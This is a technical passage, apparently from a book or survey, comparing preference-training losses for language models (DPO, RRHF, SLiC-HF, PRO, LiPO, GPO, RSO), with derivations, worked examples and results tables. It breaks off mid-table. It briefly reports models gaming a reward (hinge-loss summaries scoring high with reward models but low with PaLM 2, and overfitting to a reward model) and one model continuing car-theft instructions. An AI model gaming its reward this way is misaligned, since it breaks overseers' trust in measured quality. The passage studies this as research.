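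DPO earned the highest reward at every distance. It even beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. DPO and PPO aim at the same optimum, and with the true reward available, PPO can fall short only by failing to find it, so its shortfall on this task came from the optimization and not the reward model. It is hard to judge whether a more skilled team could have made PPO do better, although Rafailov and colleagues did normalize the rewards and tune the settings beyond those in the public code.

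### Summaries and the choice of judge

The tests on real human preferences used larger models. For summarization, DPO and PPO started from the same public SFT version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and trained on OpenAI's Reddit TL;DR comparisons. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged each summary against the human-written one.

At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, PPO's win rate fell as low as the original GPT-J's, while DPO's held up much better. DPO also beat best-of-n sampling's highest win rate. Further SFT on the preferred summaries brought no significant improvement.

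The result depends somewhat on how GPT-4 received the question. Rafailov and colleagues tried two prompts in a direct comparison between DPO, at a temperature of 0.25, and PPO, at zero. One prompt asked which summary better covered the important points, and the other also asked for concision. They then put the same question to 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects:

| Summaries compared with PPO's best | Win rate, GPT-4 (simple prompt) | Win rate, GPT-4 (concise prompt) | Win rate, people |
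|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO at a temperature of 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 rated PPO's summaries above DPO's. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries with this prompt than people did, so they used the concise prompt for their main results. This was reasonable, since the concise prompt's win rates are mostly closer to the human ones. But changing the prompt's wording moved DPO's win rate by seven points, which is more than its four-point lead in the main test.

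The human result is better evidence. It comes from 272 judgments of 150 pairs of summaries, with a margin of error of about seven points. DPO's advantage over this PPO model is therefore probably real but may be slight. Many of the summaries were evidently close in quality, since people agreed with each other on 65% of the DPO comparisons and with GPT-4 on about as many.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested both models on news articles from CNN/DailyMail, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. Unlike DPO, PPO had also trained on extra Reddit posts without human labels, which might have helped it with unfamiliar text. The researchers treat this single test as initial evidence.

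### Dialogue without a working PPO model

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used the Helpful and Harmless data and Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on the preferred replies, then applied DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare the model's output with the preferred replies in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to beat those replies, and it did about as well as best-of-128 sampling, or better.

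The dialogue experiment had no real comparison with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model trained on the same dialogues, but found no prompt or temperature that made it better than the base Pythia model. They then used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, because the two methods share an objective and because of the summarization results. The failure illustrates how hard PPO was to reproduce in early 2023, but doesn't show how DPO would have compared with a competent PPO chatbot.

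Rafailov and colleagues did not compare DPO with RRHF or SLiC-HF. Their only baseline that directly lowered the probability of rejected responses was the unweighted unlikelihood loss, and they left it out of the summarization and dialogue tests because its output was meaningless. The experiments therefore don't show whether DPO's derived loss gives better results than a margin ranking loss on the same pairs.

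Rafailov and colleagues report needing almost no tuning. They set β to 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarization, and did not search for the best value. Other groups had more trouble at first. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that it took until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that worked. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and left much larger models to future work. They also noticed a slight decline in DPO's dialogue results late in training and asked whether it was a form of the overoptimization seen with reward models.

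The sample dialogues show errors in the models, the data and the judging. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine, then explained an "arithmetic-prefix method" that it had made up. The human-preferred reply in the dataset was "11", and GPT-4, the judge, chose that reply and called it direct and accurate.

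## 30 June 2023: PRO extends the comparison to whole rankings

DPO and SLiC-HF learn from two responses at a time. RRHF accepts more, but its loss still compares them in pairs. A month after DPO, Song and colleagues at Peking University and Alibaba (where some of RRHF's authors also worked) published PRO, which uses a loss for rankings of any length. They argued that RLHF works well because the model tries many responses and receives a score for each, and that splitting a ranking into pairs loses some of this breadth. Training on long rankings might therefore replace RLHF's trial and error.

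### The loss

PRO scores a response as RRHF does, by its length-normalized log-likelihood, written s below. Given n responses ranked from best to worst, it first contrasts the best with all the others. It then drops the best and contrasts the second with those that remain, and continues until only one response is left:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{s_i}}.$$

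With two responses this is the Bradley–Terry loss, with s in place of the reward.

Suppose a model assigns mean log-probabilities of −1.2, −1.5 and −1.4 to the responses ranked first, second and third. The exponentials of these values are 0.301, 0.223 and 0.247.

- **First against the rest.** The best response has 0.301 of a total of 0.771, a share of 39%. The loss is −log 0.39 = 0.94.
- **Second against third.** The second response has 0.223 of 0.470, a share of 47.5%. The loss is −log 0.475 = 0.74.

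The total loss is 1.68, only slightly below the 1.79 of a model that scored all three responses equally, even though this model scores the best response highest.

The two contrasts push the middle response's score in opposite directions. The first lowers it with a strength of 0.29 and the second raises it with a strength of 0.53, for a net upward push of 0.24. Both contrasts lower the third response's score, with a combined strength of 0.84, and the best response's score rises with a strength of 0.61.

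PRO adds the SFT loss on the top-ranked response, to keep the text fluent:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_1), \qquad \lambda = 0.05\,(n-1)^2.$$

The weight λ rises from 0.05 for a pair to 0.8 for a ranking of five.

PRO needs only n − 1 contrasts for a ranking of n responses, whereas splitting the ranking into pairs gives n(n − 1)/2. For five responses, that is four contrasts instead of ten. Song and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it saves little computing time because most of that time goes to running the model on each response, which both approaches do n times.

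### Temperatures

A ranking doesn't show whether the second response is almost as good as the first or much worse. When a reward model has scored the responses, PRO uses the gaps between its scores r to adjust each contrast. In the contrast for response k, it divides the score of each lower-ranked response i by a temperature,

$$T_k^i = \frac{1}{r_k - r_i},$$

and divides s_k by the smallest of these temperatures. Dividing by the temperature is the same as multiplying by the gap. For a pair, the loss becomes −log σ((r₁ − r₂)(s₁ − s₂)), so a near tie has almost no effect on training.

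For longer rankings the result is less predictable. Suppose the three responses above have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. Without temperatures, the first contrast lowers the second and third responses with strengths of 0.29 and 0.32. With temperatures, the strengths are 0.11 and 0.19, so the near tie is lowered less than the bad response, as Song and colleagues intended. But if the reward model spreads the same responses twice as far apart, at 2, 1.6 and 0, the strengths become 0.31 and 0.17, and the near tie is lowered more. This happens because log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying one by a small gap moves it towards zero, which makes the response look very probable and gives it a large share of the total. Whether the temperatures work as intended therefore depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

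The temperatures also require a reward model, even when people have supplied the ranking, so PRO can do without one only in its plainer form, which leaves the temperatures out.

### The same product in DPO's appendix

The ranking loss is the negative logarithm of a probability from the Plackett–Luce model, which *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) credits to Plackett and Luce independently. The model describes someone who ranks responses by choosing the best from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice has a probability proportional to the exponential of the response's reward:

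$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

The last factor is always 1, because only one response remains. In the example, the model gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.39 × 0.475, or about 19%, slightly above the 17% it would have if all six orders were equally likely.

The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the odds of preferring one response to another don't depend on what else is on the list. This assumption can fail when responses are nearly identical, as samples from one language model often are. If people are evenly split between two answers and someone adds a copy of the first, the model predicts that each of the three will come first a third of the time, but about half of people would probably still choose the answer without a copy.

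Rafailov and colleagues had already derived a ranking loss from the same model, in an appendix to the DPO paper. They made the same substitution for the reward as in the pairwise loss, and Z(x) again cancels, this time in every fraction of the product. With ρ again for the log-ratio to the reference model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO, ranking}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{\beta \rho_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{\beta \rho_j}}.$$

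Apart from the temperatures and the SFT term, this is PRO's loss with βρ in place of s. Rafailov and colleagues ran no experiments with it. Song and colleagues reached the product differently, by extending the Bradley–Terry loss to one response against many, citing a loss from contrastive learning, and then repeating the contrast down the ranking. They describe the resemblance to Plackett–Luce as surprising and doubt that it is a coincidence. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) identifies the loss as ListMLE, which Xia and colleagues proposed in 2008 for learning to rank.

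PRO saves memory because it needs no reference model, but it trains on the probabilities of the responses instead of on how much those probabilities have changed. Its initial loss therefore depends on the probability the starting model gives each response, while DPO's loss on a ranking of three always starts at 1.79.

Averaging over tokens also makes PRO's scores much less sensitive to changes in token probabilities. For two 100-token responses, predicting the preferred one with 88% confidence takes a difference of 2 in the exponent. In DPO with β = 0.1, the two log-ratios must therefore differ by 20, or 0.2 per token. In PRO without temperatures, the mean log-probabilities must differ by 2, which makes a typical token in the worse response about seven times less probable than one in the better response. PRO therefore keeps pushing responses apart well past the point where DPO's push would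 have weakened.

### Results with LLaMA-7B

Song and colleagues published a revised version at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in March 2024. The results below come from that version, which adds a comparison with DPO.

The researchers trained LLaMA-7B on about 160,000 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data. In two further experiments, they added a third response to each pair, from either Alpaca or ChatGPT, and ranked the three with a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters. They scored the finished systems from 0 to 100 with a different reward model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. Using a second model makes it harder for a method to score well by exploiting the first one's errors, although both came from the same open project, OpenAssistant, and may share some of them.

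| Training method | Human pairs | With Alpaca's response | With ChatGPT's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best response | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| PPO | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

PRO had the highest score in two of the three settings, and DPO led narrowly in the other. In a caption kept from June, Song and colleagues write that PRO consistently earned more reward than every fine-tuned baseline, but this stopped being true when they added DPO.

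PRO's lead on human pairs comes largely from harmlessness. It scored 62.96 to DPO's 54.43 on the harmlessness test, but DPO led 50.13 to 48.51 on the basic helpfulness test. Song and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easier to learn because it depends mostly on tone and politeness, while helpful answers require knowledge that a 7-billion-parameter model may lack. Even on harmlessness, they found that earlier turns of a conversation could mislead their tuned models. When the assistant in the prompt had already begun to explain how to start a car without the key, the model continued the instructions.

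The PPO results look like another case of poor tuning. PPO scored only 0.1 points above SFT with human pairs, and five points below it with ChatGPT's responses.

Song and colleagues also asked people and GPT-4 to compare answers from the model trained on human pairs with the preferred answers in the dataset, and with RRHF's answers:

| Comparison | Judge | PRO wins | Ties | PRO loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
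| Dataset's preferred answers | People | 22.50% | 56.25% | 21.25% |
| Dataset's preferred answers | GPT-4 | 55.00% | 4.37% | 40.63% |
| RRHF | People | 40.00% | 37.50% | 22.50% |
| RRHF | GPT-4 | 60.62% | 3.75% | 35.63% |

The June version states that both people and GPT-4 judged PRO's answers better than the dataset's. The human judgments support only rough equality. The human percentages for the four parts of the test data are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 comparisons per part and 80 in all. If so, PRO won 18 and lost 17. The human comparison with RRHF is better evidence of an advantage, but on the same assumption PRO won 32 and lost 18, a difference that chance could just about explain.

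### What each part contributes

Song and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the reward scores:

| Version | Human pairs | With Alpaca's response | With ChatGPT's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |
| First contrast only | same as full | 58.11 | 67.75 |
| No temperatures | 55.04 | 58.40 | 68.40 |
| No SFT term | 53.25 | 59.71 | 67.84 |
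| No SFT term or temperatures | 46.17 | 32.33 | 43.16 |

The contrasts after the first make PRO a method for whole rankings, but dropping them lowered scores by only 0.61 and 0.22 points. With three responses, this removes only the contrast between second and third, so the effect might be larger with longer rankings. Removing the temperatures also made little difference, and with ChatGPT's responses the model did slightly better without the temperatures.

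Removing the SFT term changed the model's text more than its reward. On human pairs, the BLEU score against the dataset's preferred answers fell from 21.54 to 9.85, while the reward fell by two points. With Alpaca's responses, the reward rose.

Removing both the SFT term and the temperatures cut rewards by 9 to 26 points and lowered BLEU to between 2 and 6. With Alpaca's responses, the model scored 32.33, below the 38.94 of LLaMA without fine-tuning. Song and colleagues think that the temperatures prevent excessive penalties on responses almost as good as the best one, and that the SFT term has a similar effect by giving the best response more weight. The insensitive scores probably contribute too, since the ranking loss alone pushes responses very far apart and has no reference model to limit this. The collapse resembles that of the unweighted baseline in the DPO paper.

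### Longer rankings or better text?

Adding ChatGPT's response raised PRO's reward by 12.6 points, but it also made the ranking longer and usually made the best response in it much better. SFT uses only the best response, so its gain measures the effect of better text without the effect of a longer ranking. SFT gained 15 points from the same addition. With Alpaca's response, SFT gained 8.8 points and PRO gained 3.4. The better text can therefore account for the whole improvement.

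The ranking loss still helped, because PRO beat SFT trained on the same best responses in all three settings. Its advantage was 6.5 points with human pairs alone, but fell to 1.1 when Alpaca's response was added and to 4.1 when ChatGPT's was added. The advantage should have grown with a third response if longer rankings made the loss more useful.

In the June version, Song and colleagues extended the rankings to five responses, using text from Alpaca, ChatGPT and Curie, an older OpenAI model. They conclude that longer rankings bring larger improvements and that responses from different models help more than similar ones. This experiment has the same weakness, because each extra response is another chance to find a better one to rank first.

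Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, provide a cleaner comparison. They added responses from Curie and Alpaca, then trained models with both PRO and SFT on two, three or four responses per prompt. These are the rewards for LLaMA-7B with 24,000 prompts:

| Responses per prompt | PRO | SFT on the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.16 | 54.63 |
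| 3 | 56.26 | 56.07 |
| 4 | 57.26 | 57.30 |

With four responses per prompt, PRO's small lead disappeared. Song and colleagues write that extra responses benefit PRO more than SFT, but their results show this clearly only for a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, trained on at most 3,000 prompts. They attribute SFT's improvement to the best-of-n effect.

That study's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the loss, is to collect more responses for fewer prompts when the number of responses to label is fixed. PRO scored 57.50 with four responses to each of 12,000 prompts, and 55.16 with two responses to each of 24,000.

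*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues at Google, 2024) compared a ranking loss with a pairwise loss on the same responses. The team sampled eight responses per prompt from one SFT model, then trained on them with DPO's ranking loss and with ordinary DPO on every pair. On Reddit summaries, the ranking loss won 88.3% of comparisons with the target text, as judged by a reward model, and the pairwise loss won 88.5%. On the Anthropic dialogues, the figures were 90.6% and 91.1%. Both differences are within the margin of error. Most of the losses the team tried improved when the list grew beyond two responses, so extra responses can be useful without a loss that treats the ranking as a whole.

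Liu, Qin and colleagues also call their ranking loss "PRO", but it uses DPO's log-ratios and omits the temperatures and the SFT term. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about the Plackett–Luce product but weaker evidence about PRO as Song and colleagues used it. They also criticise PRO for ignoring how much the responses differ in quality. The plain ranking loss does ignore this, but the temperatures take it into account.

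The quality of the best response also seems to matter in DPO. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the preferred and rejected responses separately. Better preferred responses consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

Song and colleagues also tried adding the model's own responses to the rankings. During training, the current model wrote a new response to each prompt, and the reward model placed it in the ranking. The simplest version made the model overfit the reward model, much as online RRHF had, so they barred the new response from first place. The reward then fell by about a point with human pairs and with Alpaca's responses, and rose from 67.97 to 68.36 with ChatGPT's. They argue that the method works only when the underlying model is already strong, and that a reward model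 of 1.4 billion parameters may have been too small to guide a model five times its size.

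## How the four losses differ, on one worked example

RRHF, SLiC-HF, DPO and PRO all train a model to make better responses more probable relative to worse ones. But they score the responses differently, so the same model can rank a pair correctly by one method's score and incorrectly by another's.

Suppose people prefer a 20-token response to a 10-token one, and training has been running for a while:

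| | Tokens | Log-likelihood, reference model | Log-likelihood, model in training | Mean per token, model in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 20 | −32 | −30 | −1.5 |
| Other response | 10 | −11 | −12 | −1.2 |

The ranking losses, leaving out any SFT terms, are:

- **RRHF: 0.3.** It compares the means, and the preferred response trails by 0.3.
- **SLiC-HF: 19.** It compares the totals. The preferred response trails by 18 and should lead by the margin of 1.
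- **PRO: 0.854.** It compares the means, as RRHF does, but applies the logistic function to the difference: −log σ(−0.3). This is PRO without temperatures.
- **DPO: 0.554.** It compares how far each log-likelihood has moved from the reference model's. The preferred response has gained 2 and the other has lost 1, a difference of 3. With β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.3).

A logistic loss below 0.693 means that the preferred response has the higher score, so this pair is correctly ordered under DPO but not under the other three methods.

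The results differ because the methods have different starting points. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-likelihoods, so every pair starts with a gap of zero. In the other methods, a pair starts with the reference model's own log-likelihood gap, which here put the preferred response 21 points behind in total and 0.5 behind per token. The initial losses were 0.5 for RRHF, 22 for SLiC-HF, 0.974 for PRO and 0.693 for DPO. All four have fallen since, which indicates progress, but they give different measures of how much remains to be done.

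The model still gives the short response about 66 million times the probability of the long one. Much of that gap comes from length. RRHF and PRO correct for length by averaging over tokens. DPO corrects for it indirectly by subtracting the reference model's log-likelihoods, which contain much the same effect. SLiC-HF does not correct for it.

If people had preferred the short response, RRHF and SLiC-HF would both have a loss of zero and learn nothing from the pair. DPO's loss would be 0.854, because training has made the short response less likely relative to the long one. SLiC-HF's loss is often zero from the start when the preferred response is shorter, so it learns mainly from pairs in which the preferred response is longer. This could be one reason its summaries grew longer during training, in addition to the labelers' preference for longer summaries.

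The losses are on different scales, and a hinge loss pushes equally hard on every pair that is not yet in order, however large the shortfall. SLiC-HF's loss of 19 therefore does not mean that it pushes 60 times harder than RRHF.

### The design choices side by side

| | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a response | Mean log-likelihood per token | Total log-likelihood | β times the log-ratio to the reference model | Mean log-likelihood per token |
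| Shape of the loss | Hinge, no margin | Hinge, margin of 1 | Logistic | Logistic, extended to rankings |
| Length normalization | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reference model | No | No | Yes | No |
| Added SFT term | On the best response | On a human-written text or the best sample | None | On the best response |
| Pairs or lists | Every pair in a list | Pairs | Pairs (untested list version in the appendix) | Whole lists |
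| Reward model in the main experiments | Ranked the responses | None in the direct form; labelled samples in sample-and-rank | None | Set the temperatures and ranked the longer lists |

Three Google papers later grouped several of these losses into one family and together tested which of the differences in the table affect the results.

### The shape of the loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat preference training as a classification problem: given two responses, predict which one people chose. Statisticians already had many losses for classification, and Tang and colleagues turn them into preference losses with one formula:

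$$\mathcal{L} = f(\beta h), \qquad h = \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l).$$

As before, ρ_θ is a response's log-ratio to the reference model, so h is the preferred response's lead in log-ratio, which is 3 in the example. The function f must be convex (it may curve upwards but not downwards) and must slope down at zero, so that training starts by increasing the lead. Each choice of f gives a different method. With β = 0.1, the example has βh = 0.3:

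| Method | f(z) | Loss at z = 0.3 | As the lead grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 0.554 | The push weakens but never stops |
| SLiC, with log-ratios | $\max(0,\ 1-z)$ | 0.700 | The push stops at z = 1 |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | 0.490 | The push reverses beyond z = 1 |

The family also includes losses that no preference-training method had used, such as the exponential loss from AdaBoost, an older method for building classifiers.

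While the model is still close to the reference, the smooth losses all behave alike. Each is approximately

$$f(\beta h) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta h + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2 h^2.$$

The middle term falls as the preferred response's lead grows, so minimizing it trains the model to favor that response. The last term grows when the two log-ratios move apart in either direction, so it keeps the model near the reference. For DPO in the example, the three terms are 0.693, −0.150 and 0.011. They sum to 0.554, which matches the exact loss to three decimal places. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so it restrains the model only by becoming flat once the lead reaches the margin.

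This restraint differs from the KL penalty of RLHF because it acts on the responses in the dataset, while the KL penalty acts on responses sampled from the policy. Tang and colleagues measured both on a summarization task and found that they rose together while the model stayed near the reference, but the relationship weakened once the model had moved far away.

They then trained summarizers with six choices of f and a range of β values, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. For every f, quality rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point, and the peaks were about equally high. The best β was about 1 for the squared losses and about 10 for most of the others. In a second test, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge, the methods again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than that of f.

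So the logistic curve is not the source of DPO's success. But all six losses in the comparison used log-ratios. The loss that Tang and colleagues call SLiC uses DPO's score instead of the total log-likelihood and omits the SFT term, so we can infer little from the result about SLiC-HF as Google first published it.

### The score

The effect of the score is visible in an earlier experiment. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), by the SLiC-HF team and one more colleague, introduced a method called RSO. It describes DPO as logistic regression and SLiC as "almost" a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide margin between two classes. The team tried the hinge loss with each score:

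$$\max\!\big(0,\ 1-\gamma\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\ 1-\gamma h).$$

With the paper's usual setting of γ = 0.05, the example gives 1.90 for the first and 0.85 for the second. The team trained a 770-million-parameter model with both, and with DPO's loss, on human pairs and on the model's own samples labelled by a ranking model. PaLM 2 then compared the output with the dataset's target texts:

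| Loss | Score | Reddit, human pairs | Reddit, own samples | Dialogue, human pairs | Dialogue, own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | Total log-likelihood | 60.5% | 67.3% | 15.7% | 30.7% |
| Hinge | Log-ratio | 66.6% | 68.5% | 22.9% | 36.0% |
| Logistic | Log-ratio | 67.7% | 69.0% | 24.0% | 39.6% |

Switching from totals to log-ratios improved the win rate by 1 to 7 points, and switching from hinge to logistic loss added another 1 to 4. The second gain was smaller in every column. On dialogue, the source of the preference pairs mattered more than either change.

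The plain hinge loss also showed signs of reward hacking. On the Reddit data, two separate reward models gave its summaries higher scores than the log-ratio version's, but PaLM 2 rated them lower.

This is still an imperfect test of SLiC-HF. The margin in the first formula is 1/γ, so γ = 0.05 gives a margin of 20, whereas Zhao and colleagues used 1. The team lists two "tiny differences" from the original method, the missing SFT term and a simpler way of forming pairs, but not the larger margin. The missing SFT term probably did no harm, since PaLM 2's win rate on Reddit stayed between 67.4% and 67.8% when the team restored the term with weights from 0.5 to 500. The experiment did not cover the length-normalized scores of RRHF and PRO.

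### Pairs, lists and learning to rank

*LiPO* relates the same losses to "learning to rank", the study of how to train the scores that a search engine uses to order documents for a query. Liu, Qin and colleagues treat the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. They trace the hinge loss on pairs to RankSVM, from 2002, and the logistic loss on pairs to RankNet, from 2005.

Their own method, LiPO-λ, takes a more recent loss from that field. It applies DPO's logistic loss to every pair in a list but gives each pair a weight:

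$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij}\, \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

The score s is the same as in DPO, β times the log-ratio. The label ψ, between 0 and 1, measures a response's quality, and τ is the response's current rank by the model's own scores. A pair gets a large weight if the two responses differ greatly in quality and at least one is near the top of the model's ranking. For three responses with labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the model already ranks correctly, the weight is 0.57 for the best and worst, 0.24 for the best and middle, and 0.06 for the middle and worst.

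With eight responses per prompt, LiPO-λ did best on both main tasks. When PaLM 2 compared outputs with the target texts, LiPO-λ won 68.3% of the time on Reddit summaries and 47.9% on dialogue, while DPO on all pairs won 67.1% and 44.8%. When people chose among outputs from LiPO-λ, DPO and the plain ranking loss, they picked LiPO-λ's summaries 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and the ranking loss's 16%. On dialogue, they picked LiPO-λ's responses 27% of the time and those of each of the other two 20%.

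The worst results came from losses that train each response's score to match its own label, without comparing responses. Models trained with them won 40% to 49% of the time on Reddit and 22% to 26% on dialogue. Comparing responses, as all four methods from 2023 do, therefore matters far more than the details of the comparison.

A longer list of responses may help even without a full ranking. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) ran DPO on such lists and found that contrasting the best response with many worse ones worked better than contrasting it only with the worst. Using every pair brought no significant further gain. This fits the PRO experiments, in which the contrasts after the first added little.

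Liu, Qin and colleagues also state that the ranking loss makes LiPO equivalent to DPO's list version and to PRO, but they prove this only for DPO's version. PRO scores responses by mean log-likelihood, which gives the example pair a loss of 0.854, not 0.554.

### What "without a reward model" means in practice

DPO and the direct form of SLiC-HF use human labels directly in the loss. RRHF and PRO could do the same if people supplied the rankings, though PRO would have to run without temperatures. Yuan and colleagues point out that RRHF on human rankings amounts to training a reward model, because it trains the language model's scores to predict people's choices.

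These methods still need human judgments. A reward model lets a developer label as many new responses as the computing budget allows, rather than train only on responses that people have already compared.

Training the reward model can be a modest part of that compute. In the LiPO experiments, training an 11-billion-parameter ranking model took about two hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips, while training the smaller language model took about a day on 32, so the ranking model used about a sixth as many chip-hours. Generating and labelling new responses takes additional compute. LiPO compared all eight responses to a prompt with one another, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. For RRHF, sampling the responses took four to six hours on eight GPUs, as long as the training.

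The RSO paper argues that the expense is worthwhile, because judging which of two responses is better is easier to learn than writing a good one. Its method uses the judge to select training responses as well as to label them:

1. The SFT model writes 64 responses to a prompt.
2. The ranking model compares each with a baseline response from the same SFT model. The log-odds of winning become the response's reward r.
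3. The program accepts each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among those not yet accepted, and continues until it has eight.
4. The ranking model labels four pairs formed from the eight, and the language model trains on them.

With β = 0.5, a response that scores half a point below the best has a 37% chance of acceptance, and a response two points below has a 2% chance. A β near zero would keep only the top responses, as in best-of-n sampling, and a very large β would accept everything. For values of β in between, the accepted responses approximate samples from the optimal policy in DPO's derivation.

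DPO's formula for the chance of a preference holds for any two responses, whatever their source, so the team goes too far in arguing, on statistical grounds, that estimating this policy properly requires pairs sampled from it. The source still matters in practice because data is limited and a real network can't fit every pair.

With DPO's loss, RSO's selection did better than labelling ordinary samples, raising the win rate judged by PaLM 2 from 69.0% to 71.9% on Reddit and from 39.6% to 41.0% on dialogue. Human judges favoured it more clearly. On Reddit, they chose the RSO model's summaries 48% of the time, those of the model trained on human pairs 21%, and those of the model trained on ordinary samples 10%. Human pairs alone did better on this task than ordinary samples with machine labels, which complicates the argument for a reward model. On dialogue the order was reversed, at 15% for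 human pairs and 22% for ordinary samples. The comparisons between human pairs and ordinary samples change both the responses and the labels, so they can't isolate the value of the reward model.

More recent work also favours using an explicit preference model. Iterative versions of DPO, which repeat the training in rounds, usually beat the offline version. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments to find out why, and identified the explicit preference model used in those rounds as a key factor. Zhang's alternative stays offline, but trains a preference model first and then trains the policy on that model's estimated probabilities. DPO showed that preference training can work without a separate reward model, but not that leaving one out gives the best results.

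### Are they the same idea?

Liu, Qin and colleagues write that DPO, SLiC and RRHF "noticeably converge to a pairwise ranking optimization paradigm". This is right in the sense that all four methods compute a score from the language model's own probabilities, then apply a loss that falls as the better response's score rises relative to the worse one's. Since the responses already exist, gradients can pass directly through their log-likelihoods, so training needs neither reinforcement learning nor a value model.

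The other three ranking losses share DPO's weakness that both responses can become less probable without raising the loss. Suppose further training takes another 10 points from each log-likelihood in the example, leaving −40 and −22. The ranking losses of DPO and SLiC-HF don't change. RRHF's drops to zero and PRO's to 0.598, because the preferred response spreads the 10-point drop over twice as many tokens and now has the higher mean log-likelihood. RRHF and PRO also have an SFT term, which DPO lacks, that works against this by raising the preferred response's log-likelihood.

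But the methods are the same only at this general level. The papers that unify the losses give them all DPO's score, which removes the difference that made the methods disagree about the example. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead prints SLiC-HF, RRHF and PRO with their original scores. With those scores, no choice of f turns one method into another, because a total, a mean and a log-ratio can rank the same two responses differently.

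The log-ratio also connects DPO to a stated objective. Rafailov and colleagues derived their loss from the objective of RLHF, so the policy that minimizes it is the best policy for the fitted reward. Tang and colleagues prove that the same holds for every f in their family. For example, if a developer fits a reward model with the hinge loss and then finds the best policy for it under the KL penalty, that policy also minimizes the hinge loss on log-ratios. The guarantee therefore comes from the reference model in the score and does not depend on the logistic curve or the Bradley–Terry model.

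SLiC-HF's ranking term fits this theorem only if the reference model gives every possible response the same probability, since the reference terms then cancel. The KL penalty would then pull the policy towards random text, so SLiC-HF has to rely on its SFT term, its margin and early stopping to keep the language fluent. The theorem doesn't apply to RRHF and PRO, because the formula for the best policy has no division by length. They may still work well, but they can be justified only by analogy and experiment.

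A stated objective gives β a meaning, as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and lets researchers check how much reward a method achieves at each distance from that model, as Rafailov and colleagues did with film reviews. It also makes the method easier to criticize. Azar and colleagues could show that DPO's penalty fails when labels are unanimous because Rafailov and colleagues had specified what the penalty was for. The guarantee holds only at the exact minimum of the loss, and Tang and colleagues warn that training can reduce the loss on the dataset's responses without reducing the KL divergence that the objective is supposed to control.

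## Tests against each other and use since 2023

The 2023 papers left most comparisons among the four methods untried. The DPO paper tested neither RRHF nor SLiC-HF, and the PRO paper left out SLiC-HF. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* compared the losses of SLiC-HF and DPO but omitted RRHF. It explained that RRHF's loss was very similar to SLiC's and that the researchers lacked access to the other language models needed for a fair test. In 2024, researchers who had not invented any of the four methods began to run the missing comparisons.

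### RRHF, SLiC-HF and PRO against DPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues with several methods. They scored the results with an OpenAssistant reward model that played no part in training, and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of the SFT model:

| Method | Reward | Wins against SFT | Ties | Losses |
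|---|---|---|---|---|
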